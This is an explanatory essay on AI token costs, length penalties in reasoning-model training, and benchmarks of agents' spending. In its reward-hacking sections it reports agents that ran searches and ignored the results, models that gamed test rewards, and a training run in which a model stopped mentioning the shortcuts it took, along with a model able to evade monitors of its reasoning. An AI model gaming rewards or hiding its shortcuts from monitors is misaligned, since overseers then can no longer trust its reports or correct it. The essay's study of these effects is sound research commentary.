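Suppose a company spends $100,000 a month on tokens, the price halves, and its staff start using three times as many. The bill rises to $150,000, though it would have fallen if use had less than doubled. Economists call the extra use a rebound effect, or the Jevons paradox when it is large enough to increase total consumption of a resource. The paradox is named after William Stanley Jevons, who wrote in 1865 that Britain was burning far more coal even as steam engines became more efficient.

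The effect on electricity use depends on why the price fell. If it fell because each token now needs half as much electricity, using three times as many tokens raises electricity use by half. If it fell because the seller accepted a smaller profit, the same increase in tokens triples electricity use, because each token needs as much electricity as before.

Many people think AI is following Jevons's pattern. *After blowing through its entire 2026 AI budget in months* (Rogelberg, 2026) cites a brief by the consultancy Bain, which found that the cost per token halved between December 2024 and December 2025 while use grew by 450%. Because use rose to 5.5 times its earlier level at half the cost per token, spending rose to about 2.75 times its earlier level.

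But those figures don't show how much of the growth the lower price caused. With an elasticity of −1, halving the price would double use, and other causes would have to explain a further 2.75-fold increase. With an elasticity of −0.5, halving the price would raise use by only about 40%, leaving almost a fourfold increase to explain. One obvious possible cause is heavier use of AI agents, which became much more capable over that year.

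Use can also grow quickly when prices go up. Yicai Global's *DeepSeek to Raise Prices as OpenAI Offers Latest Cut Amid Industry Shift* reports that another Chinese developer, Zhipu, raised its prices by 83% in the first quarter of 2026, while the number of requests it received rose by 400%. Demand was probably growing so fast that Zhipu could charge more.

Average prices can also mislead because they depend on what customers choose to buy. Vercel's *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%* (2026) reports that the average price its customers paid fell by 13.6% in July while their spending rose by 37%, which implies that they used 59% more tokens. At about the same time, DeepSeek, whose models were then very cheap, became the second-largest supplier on Vercel's service. Part of the fall in the average price may therefore have come from customers switching to cheaper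 models rather than from sellers cutting their prices.

The opposite happened on OpenRouter in 2025. Demirer and colleagues found that the cheapest model as capable as GPT-4 had become about 1,000 times cheaper over two years, but the average price customers paid hardly changed because they kept moving to better models. It stayed near $1 per million tokens read and fluctuated between $2 and $4 per million written. Token use still grew enormously. Cheaper tokens can't have caused that growth, since the tokens people bought weren't cheaper, though one can describe it as a rebound from cheaper intelligence.

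Some large customers have recently paid less per token and also spent less. Fortune (2026) reported in September that American businesses using Ramp, a corporate spending platform, were paying 68 cents per million tokens, down from $1.15 in March. The share of their use going to the most advanced models fell from about 53% to 45% between early August and September. The top 1% of spenders cut their spending per employee by almost 10% in August. One month is too short to establish a trend, but a strong rebound in use should have raised spending.

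A large rebound over several years is still possible. Demirer and colleagues point out that a company may need time to decide whether to use AI and to build products around it, so a lower price today could lead to more use next year. Their method measures responses to day-to-day price differences, so it would miss such an effect.

The recent tariff changes would allow better tests. DeepSeek's price for the same model halves at noon and at 6 pm in Beijing, so researchers with its usage records could compare usage in the minutes before and after each drop. GitHub moved customers with monthly plans to token billing on 1 June but left those with annual plans on the old system until their plans expired. Comparing the two groups would show only roughly how metering affected usage, because GitHub also increased the number of premium requests that annual customers used up with each model.

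### Employees who don't see the bill

All these estimates treat the customer as one decision-maker, but in a company the person using the tokens usually isn't the one paying.

Engineers who don't pay for the AI they use don't always waste their company's money. If an engineer's time costs the company $100 an hour and $10 of tokens saves half an hour, the company is $40 better off. Waste is more likely to come from small choices, such as which model to use. Anthropic charges half as much for Claude Opus 5 as for its more advanced Fable 5, but an engineer who pays for neither has little reason to find out whether Opus 5 would be good enough.

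Some employers have gone further and rewarded heavy use, which works like a negative price. Uber encouraged its staff to use AI coding tools as much as possible, and Fortune (2026) reported in May that an internal leaderboard ranked teams by total use. A team could climb it by giving agents pointless work, just as a paper mill could earn money by inflating its baseline.

Uber spent its 2026 budget for AI coding tools in four months. Its chief technology officer, Praveen Neppalli Naga, told Bratton (2026), in *Uber CTO Shows How Claude Code Can Blow Up AI Budgets*, that he was "back to the drawing board". Andrew Macdonald, its chief operating officer, said it was hard to connect the growing use of Claude Code with more useful features for customers.

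Uber then capped each employee's spending at $1,500 a month for each coding tool, according to Bloomberg's *Uber Caps Usage of AI Tools Like Claude Code to Manage Costs* (2026). The limits are separate, so an engineer who reaches the limit for Claude Code can continue in another tool, such as Cursor.

In August, Naga said that Uber had quadrupled the number of employees using the most advanced AI tools while reducing its cost per token. Rogelberg reports that Uber made better use of caching, changed the tools' default model, tested new models for efficiency and showed engineers what they were spending per hour. Naga said this was "not because we've restricted access", which seems inconsistent with the limits Bloomberg had reported two months earlier. He didn't say whether Uber's total use had gone up or down.

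Most of these measures would work even if engineers ignored cost. Caching happens automatically, and many people will keep the company's default model. Only the spending display relies on engineers to respond, and they have less reason to do so than the Connecticut households with electricity displays, because those households kept the money they saved.

Google's auctions suggest a way to give employees a reason to avoid wasting computing without charging them personally. Each team had its own budget, so wasting computing on one project left it less to spend on others. A company could do the same with AI tokens by giving each team a budget and letting it spend what it saves on something else it wants. Uber, by contrast, limits spending on each tool separately, so an engineer who spends only $500 of the $1,500 limit for Claude Code gets nothing for the other $1,000.

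## Penalising length when reasoning models are trained

Uber's engineers had little reason to save tokens because somebody else paid for them. Token prices don't affect a language model directly either, but its developer can give long answers a lower reward during training.

Developers mostly penalise length in reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer. The working often makes the answer more accurate, but it can run to thousands of tokens for a trivial question. Zhu and Li (2025), in *Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models*, survey attempts to shorten it. They cite evidence that a model's first solution is usually right, and that the checks and alternative solutions it writes afterwards add little accuracy.

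Asking for a short answer, or stating a price in the prompt, is easier than retraining the model. But Zhu and Li report that models trained with reinforcement learning often write out their working even when told to skip it. Models trained to imitate another model's worked solutions follow the same instruction more reliably.

### What the penalty does

In a widely used form of reinforcement learning, training on a maths question works like this:

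1. The model writes several answers to the same question.
2. A program checks each answer and gives it a reward.
3. The program compares each reward with the others in the group and turns it into a score.
4. Training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely and answers like the low-scoring ones less likely.

Peng, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Think Dense, Not Long*, give the usual formula for adding a length penalty at step 2:

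reward for a correct answer = 1 − γ × length

reward for a wrong answer = 0

Length is measured in tokens, and γ (gamma) is a small number that the developer chooses. If γ is 0.0001, a correct answer of 2,000 tokens earns a reward of 0.8.

A reward of 0.8 is a number that only affects which kinds of answer training strengthens. The model doesn't receive anything it could save up and spend on a harder question later. Once training ends, the penalty no longer applies, but the model keeps writing shorter answers, much as Kyoto's households kept using less electricity after the peak prices ended.

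In theory, γ still works as a price. Suppose a model gets 60% of questions right with 2,000 tokens of working and 80% right with 4,000. If γ is 0.0001, the average reward is 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48 for the short working and 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48 for the long, so the gain in accuracy only just offsets the penalty for the extra tokens. If γ is 0.00001, the average reward is 0.59 for the short working and 0.77 for the long. Cutting γ to a tenth should therefore lead the model to write more.

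### How the stated price can disappear

That reasoning ignores step 3. In the version of reinforcement learning that Peng and colleagues analyse, the score is:

score = (reward − group mean) ÷ standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how much the rewards in the group vary. Dividing by it puts every question on a similar scale, but it also removes much of the information about the size of the length penalty.

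Suppose the model writes four correct answers, two with 1,000 tokens and two with 3,000. If γ, the penalty per token, is 0.0001, the rewards are 0.9, 0.9, 0.7 and 0.7. Their mean is 0.8 and their standard deviation is 0.1, so the short answers score +1 and the long ones −1. If γ is 0.00001, the rewards are 0.99, 0.99, 0.97 and 0.97. The mean is 0.98 and the standard deviation is 0.01, so the scores are again +1 and −1. Training therefore pushes just as hard towards short answers, even though the penalty per token is 90% lower.

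Now suppose that one of the short answers and one of the long answers are wrong.

| Group | γ | Short and correct | Long and correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four correct | 0.0001 | +1 | −1 | none |
| All four correct | 0.00001 | +1 | −1 | none |
| Two correct, two wrong | 0.0001 | +1.23 | +0.74 | −0.98 |
| Two correct, two wrong | 0.00001 | +1.02 | +0.98 | −1.00 |

Training now strengthens the long correct answer instead of weakening it. The gap between the two correct answers has shrunk from 2 to 0.49 with the higher length penalty and to 0.04 with the lower one. The size of the penalty matters again because most of the standard deviation now comes from the difference between right and wrong answers.

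The result also depends on which answers are wrong. If both short ones are wrong, training favours long answers whatever the penalty. If all four are wrong, they all earn zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

Length pressure is therefore strongest on questions that the model always gets right, which is roughly where a developer would want it. But the developer hasn't chosen its strength. Four correct answers of 1,000, 1,000, 1,010 and 1,010 tokens would also score +1 and −1, so a saving of 10 tokens counts as much as a saving of 2,000. (Training software often adds a tiny constant to the standard deviation, which makes a difference only when the rewards are almost identical.)

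Under a price like this, a shopper's basket would cost the same whatever the price tags said, and the shopper could save only by buying less than the other customers.

### Kimi k1.5 and L1

The Chinese company Moonshot AI trained Kimi k1.5, a reasoning model it described in January 2025, with an early length penalty designed as a contest between answers. The shortest answer in each group got a bonus of 0.5, the longest got a deduction of 0.5, and the others fell in between according to their length. Wrong answers could receive a deduction but not a bonus.

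If every answer in the group becomes half as long, these bonuses and deductions stay the same. The pressure to be shorter than the rest of the group therefore continues however short the answers get. Moonshot also found that the penalty could slow learning early on, so it first trained the model without it.

L1, which Pranjal Aggarwal and Sean Welleck introduced in 2025, instead lets the user choose the length by giving a number of tokens in the prompt. In training, the model lost a little reward for every token over or under that number. In another version, the number was a maximum. On maths problems, the first version's answers were within about 3% of the requested length on average.

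L1's user can change the length without retraining the model, which Kimi's penalty doesn't allow. But the user has to know how many tokens to allow for a question. With a price, the user would only have to know how much a right answer is worth.

### A penalty that adjusts itself

A developer who has a target for average answer length, but doesn't know which γ will achieve it, can let the training software raise the penalty when the average is above the target and lower it when the average is below.

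Suppose the target is 2,000 tokens. After each round, the software adds 0.00001 to γ for every 1,000 tokens by which the average exceeds the target, and subtracts at the same rate if the average falls short.

1. γ starts at 0.00003 and the answers average 4,000 tokens, so γ rises to 0.00005.
2. The next answers average 3,000 tokens, so γ rises to 0.00006.
3. The next average 1,500 tokens, so γ falls to 0.000055.

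If this process settles, the average is 2,000 tokens and γ equals the shadow price of the target. If the model would have averaged 1,500 tokens without the penalty, γ falls to zero.

A target for average answer length is more flexible than a limit on each answer. With a target, the model can write 500 tokens on each of several easy questions and 6,000 on a hard one, while a limit of 2,000 tokens per answer would rule out the longer answer.

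However, dividing by the standard deviation interferes with the adjustment. When every answer in a group is correct, changing γ does not affect the scores unless it is set to zero, which removes the length pressure. The software can therefore adjust the strength of the pressure only through questions that the model sometimes gets wrong. Developers can avoid this by scoring correctness and length separately and choosing how much weight to give each.

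Jinyan Su and Claire Cardie's *Thinking Fast and Right* (2025) sets a target for accuracy instead of token count. Its length penalty rises while the model's accuracy stays above a reference level and falls when accuracy drops below it. Many developers would find an accuracy target easier to set, because they have a better idea of how accurate the model needs to be than of how many tokens it should use.

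### Two faults in the usual penalty

Peng and colleagues identify two faults in the usual formula. One, which they call dilution of the length baseline, appears when a group contains wrong answers.

In the group with two correct and two wrong answers, both correct answers would beat the group average by 0.5 without a length penalty. With γ at 0.0001, the penalty reduces that margin by 0.2 for the 3,000-token correct answer and leaves it unchanged for the 1,000-token one. A fair comparison between the two, which average 2,000 tokens, would lower the longer answer's margin by 0.1 and raise the shorter one's by 0.1. The results differ because wrong answers get zero reward whatever their length, which lowers the group's average length penalty.

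Both correct answers therefore score 0.1 lower than they should, which reduces the reward for being right. The gap between them is still 0.2, so dilution alone doesn't strengthen the preference for the shorter one. Dividing by the standard deviation then weakens that preference. This may explain why Peng and colleagues first say that wrong answers make the length penalty too harsh, and later that wrong answers weaken the push for brevity.

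The other fault is that a fixed γ does not adjust the penalty to a question's difficulty. It can suppress reasoning that a hard question needs, and Peng and colleagues argue that it can also be too lenient on easy ones.

Economists might defend a fixed penalty per token because a model should still write at length on a hard question if the extra tokens improve its chances enough. This defence assumes that the model has already learned which tokens are worth writing. Early in training, it may solve a hard question only once in many attempts, and the penalty can discourage long attempts before enough of them have succeeded.

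Peng and colleagues' own method compares the length of each correct answer only with the other correct ones. It multiplies the length pressure by the share of answers that were correct, so the pressure is weaker on hard questions. Another setting controls how much weight length gets relative to correctness. With all four answers correct in the earlier example, and the lowest of the three settings in their sensitivity test, each long answer would score about −0.06 instead of −1.

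### What the penalties saved

Peng and colleagues tried these methods on two small reasoning models with about 1.5 billion parameters each. They trained the models on 2,470 competition maths questions, with eight answers to each, and then tested them on four sets of questions. These ranged in difficulty from the school word problems in GSM8K to the 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME). The table gives accuracy and the average number of tokens per answer.

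| Model and training | GSM8K | AIME 2025 | Average of all four tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| **DeepScaleR** before training | 86.9%, 1,700 | 31.1%, 8,301 | 72.5%, 4,522 |
| No length penalty | 87.2%, 1,424 | 30.8%, 7,994 | 72.5%, 4,182 |
| Usual penalty | 77.2%, 224 | 27.5%, 6,437 | 68.3%, 2,981 |
| 4,000-token limit | 87.1%, 1,433 | 30.8%, 7,044 | 72.1%, 3,824 |
| Peng and colleagues' method | 86.9%, 672 | 29.8%, 6,109 | 72.2%, 3,095 |
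| **DeepSeek-R1-Distill** before training | 81.2%, 1,683 | 21.9%, 12,158 | 65.0%, 6,612 |
| No length penalty | 85.1%, 1,921 | 25.0%, 11,202 | 68.1%, 6,061 |
| Usual penalty | 76.1%, 421 | 23.3%, 10,160 | 64.6%, 4,747 |
| 4,000-token limit | 83.2%, 1,138 | 25.2%, 8,879 | 66.7%, 4,590 |
| Peng and colleagues' method | 85.0%, 1,211 | 26.5%, 9,616 | 68.5%, 4,908 |

The usual penalty did the most damage on the easiest questions, where it was far too harsh. It shortened DeepScaleR's GSM8K answers by 87% and lowered accuracy by almost 10 percentage points, compared with less than 4 points on the AIME. The reason may be the effect shown in the normalisation example, where even a tiny γ produces the full pressure to be brief when the model gets a question right every time, as it does with easy ones. The experiment didn't test this explanation, and GSM8K was not among the training questions.

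Peng and colleagues' method shortened DeepScaleR's answers on GSM8K by 60% with no loss of accuracy. It shortened the DeepSeek model's answers by only 28%. On the AIME, DeepScaleR's answers became 26% shorter and its accuracy fell slightly, while the DeepSeek model's answers became 21% shorter and its accuracy rose by 4.6 points.

Most of that rise came from the additional training, since the DeepSeek model also improved by 3.1 points when trained without a length penalty. The remaining 1.5 points amount to about 7 of 480 answers, because the AIME has 30 questions and the model attempted each 16 times. It is safer to conclude that the method saved tokens with little loss of accuracy than that it made the model better at maths.

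Adjusting the length penalty for problem difficulty seems to have helped. When Peng and colleagues removed this adjustment, the DeepSeek model's AIME answers became 624 tokens shorter, but its accuracy fell from 26.5% to 21.9%. On easier maths problems, removing it made almost no difference. The developer still has to choose the overall strength of the penalty. In a test of different strengths, AIME accuracy fell from 24.9% to 23.1% as the penalty got stronger, and every result was below the 26.5% in the main experiment.

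### A limit during training

The rows for a 4,000-token limit compare a price with ThinkPrune, which is closer to a cap because an answer earns nothing unless the model finishes it within the limit. The limit applied only in training. In the tests, the models could write up to 16,384 tokens, and both wrote far more than 4,000 on the AIME.

For the DeepSeek model, the limit produced answers that were more accurate on average and slightly shorter than those produced with the usual penalty. For DeepScaleR, the limit kept nearly four points of accuracy that the penalty lost, but left the answers 28% longer.

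The limit saved no tokens on DeepScaleR's GSM8K answers compared with training without a length penalty. The average answer was already well under 4,000 tokens, so the limit rarely applied and its shadow price was close to zero. The penalty kept pushing every answer to be shorter, so it can remove more waste but also more useful working.

The better method for DeepScaleR depends on how much weight accuracy gets relative to tokens saved. Peng and colleagues rank the methods with a formula in which a 1% relative fall in accuracy cancels out a 5% saving in tokens. By this formula, the limit scores 0.13 and the usual penalty 0.05. If a 1% fall cancelled out only a 1% saving, the penalty would score about 0.28 and the limit about 0.15. Peng and colleagues' own method would score higher than both under either weighting.

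Their results may not carry over to other tasks. Most of the training methods that Zhu and Li list were also tested on maths, many of them on the same family of small models. A program can check a maths answer, but not whether an essay or a piece of advice has become too short. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that their method relies on answers being clearly right or wrong.

### Short answers for the wrong reasons

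DeepScaleR's 224-token answers saved about 15,000 tokens for every right answer lost. That was a good result if the developer valued a right answer at less than 15,000 tokens. If the developer wanted equally accurate answers with less padding, it was reward hacking, because the reward favoured answers that were worse for the developer's purpose.

If the length penalty is too large, training could favour wrong answers over long correct ones. With a γ of 0.0001, a correct answer of 12,158 tokens, the DeepSeek model's original average on the AIME, would score −0.22, while a wrong answer would score zero. A developer can prevent this by using a smaller γ or by limiting the total deduction for length.

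Wrong answers use computing too, but penalising them for length would teach a model, over many hard questions, to give up quickly, because the shortest answer gets the best score when every answer in a group is wrong. Kimi k1.5's rule reduces this problem by denying short wrong answers a bonus, but it still penalises long ones. If one wrong answer has 1,000 tokens and another has 3,000, the short one gets nothing and the long one loses 0.5, so training still favours the short one.

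### A theorem about reward hacking

A better formula can fix particular faults like these, but ruling out reward hacking altogether is much harder. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) studies when a developer can be sure that raising the measured reward will never reduce the true reward, which reflects what the developer wants.

A cleaning robot illustrates the problem. Its owner values a clean attic, bedroom and kitchen equally but rewards it only for cleaning the attic. The robot then scores higher for cleaning the attic alone than for cleaning the bedroom and kitchen, although the owner would prefer two clean rooms to one.

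They call two rewards hackable if, for some pair of behaviours A and B, one reward ranks A above B and the other ranks B above A. A length penalty easily meets this definition if the developer cares only about accuracy. If γ is 0.0001, a model that is right 90% of the time with 4,000-token answers earns 0.54 on average, while one that is right 80% of the time with 1,000-token answers earns 0.72, so the penalty favours the less accurate model.

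The theorem concerns policies, which are complete rules giving the probability of every action in every situation. For a language model, the situation is the text so far and the action is the next token. Skalse and colleagues proved that two rewards are unhackable only if they rank all the policies in exactly the same order or at least one of them gives every policy the same value. A measured reward that is simpler than the true one will therefore nearly always be hackable, even among policies that come close to the highest possible reward.

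The proof requires a finite number of situations and actions, and a reward at each step that depends only on the current situation and action. The set of possible policies must also contain an open set, which roughly means that some policy's probabilities can all shift slightly, in any combination, without the policy leaving the set.

A language model with a maximum length meets the first two conditions if the situation includes all the text so far. It probably doesn't meet the third, because there are far more possible texts than adjustable numbers in the model, so training can't change the probability of each next token independently. The theorem therefore doesn't strictly apply to the policies a particular model can learn.

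Skalse and colleagues proved a more encouraging result for finite sets of policies: as long as the policies don't all behave identically, every true reward has at least one non-trivial, unhackable proxy that ranks them differently. A length penalty may not be one of these proxies, though, and the 90% and 80% models show how easily it can fail. Skalse and colleagues also stress that a hackable reward won't necessarily lead to hacking, because training may never find the behaviour that exploits it.

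Reward hacking can also increase computing use. In *Proof-of-Use*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2025) studied research agents whose training rewarded them for calling search tools in the correct format and for giving the right final answer. Some agents learned to run searches and ignore the results. Changing the content of the results did not change these agents' answers, so the searches wasted computing.

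Penalising each search would discourage these empty calls, but it could also discourage useful ones. Ma and colleagues instead rewarded agents for citing the search results they had used, and tested whether changing those results affected what the agents did next.

Current models differ widely in how often they hack rewards. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports that in tests by the security company Gray Swan, the rate was 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. The tests covered shortcuts in general, so they don't show how either model would respond to a length penalty. But the size of the gap suggests that developers can do a lot to reduce reward hacking, even if no reward is perfect.

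### When a model stops mentioning its shortcuts

A penalty can also change what a model writes about its behaviour without improving the behaviour. If training penalises reasoning that mentions a shortcut, the model can avoid the penalty by taking fewer shortcuts or by no longer mentioning them.

Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes an example from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Google analysed an existing training run in which the model's written reasoning had affected its reward. During training, terms associated with reward hacking became 61% less common, but features of the model's solutions that suggested hacking became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

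If the 26% rise reflects the number of shortcuts, for every 100 shortcuts at the start there were 126 at the end, and the number the model didn't mention rose from about 11 to 46. Anyone who judged the training by reading the model's reasoning would have thought it was working.

Google also looked at a comparable run in which the reasoning was hidden from the process that assigned the reward. The model kept mentioning its shortcuts about as often as before. This is good evidence that training on the reasoning caused the model to stop mentioning them in the original run, although that run was small and didn't contribute to any production model.

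The blogger thezvi's *Gemini 4 Argon* quotes Google as saying that the company avoids training models directly against the monitors that read their reasoning. A model that learns to satisfy the monitor may become harder to supervise.

A length penalty discourages every sentence that isn't needed for the reward, including one that admits a shortcut, though Google's run did not test such a penalty. Suppose a model takes the same shortcut in four answers that all pass the checking program. Two answers have 1,000 tokens, and the other two have an extra 20-token sentence admitting the shortcut. After normalisation, the answers without the admission score +1 and those with it score −1, however small γ is.

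Real answers differ in many other ways, so the pressure on any one sentence would usually be much weaker. A model also needs some written reasoning to solve hard problems. According to thezvi, Argon can often evade monitors of its reasoning when motivated to, but it then does worse on hard tasks. A length penalty may therefore hide more of the reasoning on easy tasks, which the model can do without writing much down.

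OpenAI researchers found in *Monitoring Monitorability* (2025) that monitors generally judged a model's behaviour better when the model wrote longer reasoning. This is indirect evidence, and it doesn't show that a length penalty would make a model conceal more, because the researchers varied how long models reasoned without penalising length in training.

To test this directly, researchers could train several copies of the same model with different length penalties, give them tasks that encourage shortcuts, and count the shortcuts each copy didn't mention. If some copies took more shortcuts than others, the researchers would have to compare the share of shortcuts each left unmentioned, as Google did. They would also have to identify shortcuts from the finished work, because the penalty might have changed the reasoning.

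## Giving AI agents a price list and a budget

An agent's owner can write prices and a budget into the text the model reads and let the agent weigh costs against benefits, instead of relying on a penalty during training.

### Questions with priced tools

*EcoAgent-Bench* (Wu, Gong and colleagues, 2026) tested how well agents do this. The team, from the software company Atlassian, adapted 304 tasks from existing collections of research questions. Each task has a budget, and most offer actions from this list, priced in made-up units.

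| Action | Price |
|---|---|
| Look up how a tool works | 4 |
| Look for other tools | 8 |
| Search local documents by keyword | 18 |
| Read a document | 22 |
| Search a saved copy of web results | 70 |
| Hire a deep research agent | 260 |
| Ask a human | 520 |

The agent should spend more on some tasks than on others. For 115 questions, the team removed a necessary fact from the local documents, so the agent could answer only by buying deep research. For another 72, an ordinary search found the answer, so deep research was a waste. In a further 107 tasks, the agent had all the evidence and had to choose between a cheap model and one costing eight times as much. The cheap model was good enough for 53 of them. The last ten questions had false premises, and the agent was supposed to check the evidence and then decline to answer.

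One hard question, with a budget of 480, is which comics brand a song on a 1977 album mentions (Marvel). One easy question, with a budget of 90, is who introduced a 14th-century notation system (John Kukuzelis). A script that always bought deep research answered both correctly but failed the easy task because it spent 364 on it.

Wu and colleagues define the value of an attempt as:

right answer, within budget: R − λ × cost

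wrong answer, within budget: −λ × cost

over budget: minus infinity

R is the value of a right answer, and λ (lambda) is the weight on each unit of cost. If R is 1,000 and λ is 1, a right answer that costs 82 units is worth 918, and a wrong answer at the same cost is worth −82. The formula combines a price with a hard limit, because every unit spent lowers the value and going over budget is never worthwhile.

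### When more research is worth buying

An ideal agent would buy research if it could afford it and if:

R × increase in the chance of a right answer > λ × price

Suppose again that a right answer is worth 1,000 units and λ is 1. Deep research is priced at 260 units, so it is worth using only if it raises the chance of success by more than 26 percentage points. Raising the chance from 0.2 to 0.8 adds 600 units of expected value, which justifies the price, but raising it from 0.95 to 0.98 adds only 30. A keyword search is priced at 18 units, so it needs to add only 1.8 points to break even.

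A cheap search can also be worthwhile because it shows whether deep research is necessary. Suppose that searching and reading one document costs 40 units and answers half of an agent's questions, while deep research costs 260 units and answers all of them. An agent that searches first, and buys deep research only when the search fails, spends an average of 170 units per question (40 plus half of 260), compared with 260 for an agent that always buys deep research.

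Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald developed the general theory in *Principles of metareasoning* (1991). They called the central quantity the value of computation. *Learning to select computations* (2017) defines it as how much a decision is expected to improve if the agent does a computation and then continues optimally, minus the cost of all the computing involved. When no further computation has a positive value, the agent should stop thinking and act. *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models* (2024) applied the same rule to language models.

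The rule is easy to state but harder to apply, because an agent has to estimate its current chance of success and how much research would improve that chance. A household deciding whether to run its air conditioner at 65 cents per kWh already knows from experience what it would get for the money.

### What the agents bought

Wu and colleagues tested three models that chose from the price list, along with scripts that followed fixed rules. The table shows how often each succeeded, meaning that it answered correctly, consulted evidence where required and stayed within budget. The first group combines the research and model-choice tasks, many of which call for spending, and the second combines the easy and false-premise questions.

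| Agent | First group (222 tasks) | Second group (82 tasks) | All tasks | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | 30% | 7% | 24.0% | 207 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 22% | 6% | 17.4% | 268 |
| GPT-5.4 | 4% | 5% | 3.9% | 97 |
| Script that always buys research | 100% | 12% | 76.3% | 335 |
| Script that tries cheap tools first | 24% | 34% | 26.6% | 71 |
| Script that plans around the budget | 50% | 22% | 42.4% | 173 |

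The scripts could read the correct answer once they had taken a step that would reveal it, so comparing them with the models isn't fair. But they show why overall success is a poor measure of how economically an agent spends. The script that always bought research did best overall because most tasks were in the first group, but it overspent on every easy question. Wu and colleagues therefore also score each agent by the worse of its two group results.

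Sonnet and Gemini searched too much and went over budget on 74% and 99% of the easy questions, respectively. GPT-5.4 instead often gave up or answered from memory. It spent the least per task, but so few of its attempts succeeded that it spent about 2,500 units per success, compared with about 860 for Sonnet.

These scores depend on both economic judgement and the ability to answer questions, since an agent can buy the right research and still misread it. Wu and colleagues separated the two by giving agents the same tasks with different budgets and recording what they bought.

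### Budget conditioning

Answering one of the 115 hard questions cost about 322 units, including the deep research. GPT-5.4 attempted all of them with a budget of 202 units, then 370, then 644. A good agent would never have bought the research at the lowest budget and would usually have bought it at the other two. GPT-5.4 bought it for 0, 1 and 3 of the 115 questions, respectively. In most attempts at every budget, it used no tools.

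An agent can stay within any budget by never buying anything. Budget conditioning is harder, because the agent has to change what it does when the price or the budget changes. GPT-5.4 was cheap to run, but its behavior barely changed with its budget.

For the easy questions, the team tested all three models with budgets of 90, 240 and 480.

| | Budget of 90 | Budget of 240 | Budget of 480 |
|---|---|---|---|
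| GPT-5.4, average spending | 34 | 62 | 90 |
| Claude Sonnet, average spending | 122 | 161 | 191 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, average spending | 116 | 191 | 248 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, share of tasks with deep research | 1.4% | 1.4% | 19.4% |

All three agents spent more when they had a larger budget, although the questions were the same and a cheap search was still enough. Gemini's purchases of deep research rose from one task to 14 at the only budget that covered the 260-unit price, so it responded to the budget by buying research it could afford but didn't need. Sonnet and Gemini also spent more than 90 units on average when their budget was 90, so the stated budget didn't reliably limit spending.

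Each model tried each task only once per budget, so the difference between one purchase and three could easily be due to chance. But chance could not explain the failure to buy research in at least 112 of 115 tasks. Only GPT-5.4 was tested on the hard version, so other models might have done better.

The prices are invented, but the main conclusions don't depend on the exact numbers. When Wu and colleagues multiplied or divided every price by a random factor of up to two, the cheaper option never switched between the intended course of action and the mistaken one. With factors of up to three, it switched in at most 0.1% of trials. It is less clear how agents would behave with real money or much larger price differences.

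Gemini 2.5 Pro dates from June 2025 and GPT-5.4 from March 2026, and their developers have since released much more capable models. The results show that a model can be good at research but bad at deciding when to pay for it, but they don't show how common this problem is today.

### Coding agents with no record of purchases

Wu and colleagues also gave the tasks to two coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, which did far better. Claude Code running the Opus 4.8 model succeeded on 65.1% of tasks, including 54% of the first group and 96% of the second. It would be natural to conclude that coding agents spend more sensibly, but the test didn't record which priced actions they took. The researchers instead calculated a cost afterwards:

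cost = 10 + 0.5 × seconds taken + 10 × files changed + 5 × files created

By this formula, an agent that worked for 54 seconds without touching a file would cost 37 units, which was Claude Code's average. It would cost the same whether it spent that time on expensive research or on a keyword search. The agents saw a different price list, in which research cost 200, and never saw the formula.

No run exceeded the limit on this calculated cost, so a run counted as successful whenever its answer was correct. The agents' working folders also described the tools available for each kind of task, which may have helped the agents pick the right one. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that these results can't show that the agents chose economically.

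### Finding the cheapest route

*CostBench* (Liu, Qian and colleagues, 2025) gives agents a simpler economic problem. The agent plans part of a trip in a fixed series of steps, and every valid route leads to the same result, so it only has to find the cheapest one. Each step has a basic tool that costs between 15 and 25 units. The agent can also buy bundles that cover several consecutive steps, and a bundle may cost slightly more or less than its parts bought separately.

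Suppose three steps cost 20, 18 and 22 units, or 60 in total. A bundle of the first two costs 35, and a bundle of the last two costs 43. The cheapest way to complete all three is to buy the first bundle and the last step, for 57. Finding the cheapest combination quickly gets harder as tasks get longer. If there is a bundle for every run of consecutive steps except the whole task, an agent can complete five steps in 15 ways and eight steps in 127.

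GPT-5 found the cheapest route in 95.5% of five-step tasks but only 74.8% of eight-step ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro's success rate fell from 83.7% to 35.2%. A route that costs even slightly more than the cheapest one counts as a failure.

The models seem to have been trying to save money. They did better when prices differed more, and those that wrote out more of the possible routes before choosing were right more often. Their mistakes seem to have come more from incomplete searches than from indifference to cost.

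The agents had more trouble when prices changed partway through a task without an announcement. GPT-5's success rate fell by about 20 percentage points and Gemini's by almost 40. In the hardest version, GPT-5 found the cheapest route only 34.9% of the time. An operator who wants agents to follow a changing electricity price would probably do better to announce each change than to rely on the agents to notice it.

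### Giving the model the odds

The agent can read every number it needs in CostBench, but in EcoAgent-Bench it has to guess how much research will help. In *Calibrate-Then-Act*, Ding, Tomlin and Durrett (2026) tested the effect of giving an agent such an estimate.

They began with a game in which one of three boxes contains a prize. The player can guess right away or check boxes first, but each check shrinks the prize. If each check multiplies the prize by 0.7, the best strategy is to guess when the most likely box has more than a 70% chance of containing the prize, and otherwise to check that box.

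Qwen3-8B, a small model from Alibaba, followed the best strategy in 23% of 100 games when it didn't know each box's chances, and in 94% when it did. Some improvement was inevitable, because nobody could follow the strategy reliably without knowing the chances. But the model also needed to reason in writing. When it knew the chances but had written reasoning turned off, it followed the best strategy only 20% of the time.

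Ding and colleagues then gave the model 1,000 factual questions. It could answer 22.6% correctly from memory and 57.8% after looking up the answers, but looking up an answer multiplied the reward by a number between 0.1 and 0.65. For a question of average difficulty, a lookup was worthwhile if the multiplier was above about 0.39. The multiplier only weakly affected the model's choices.

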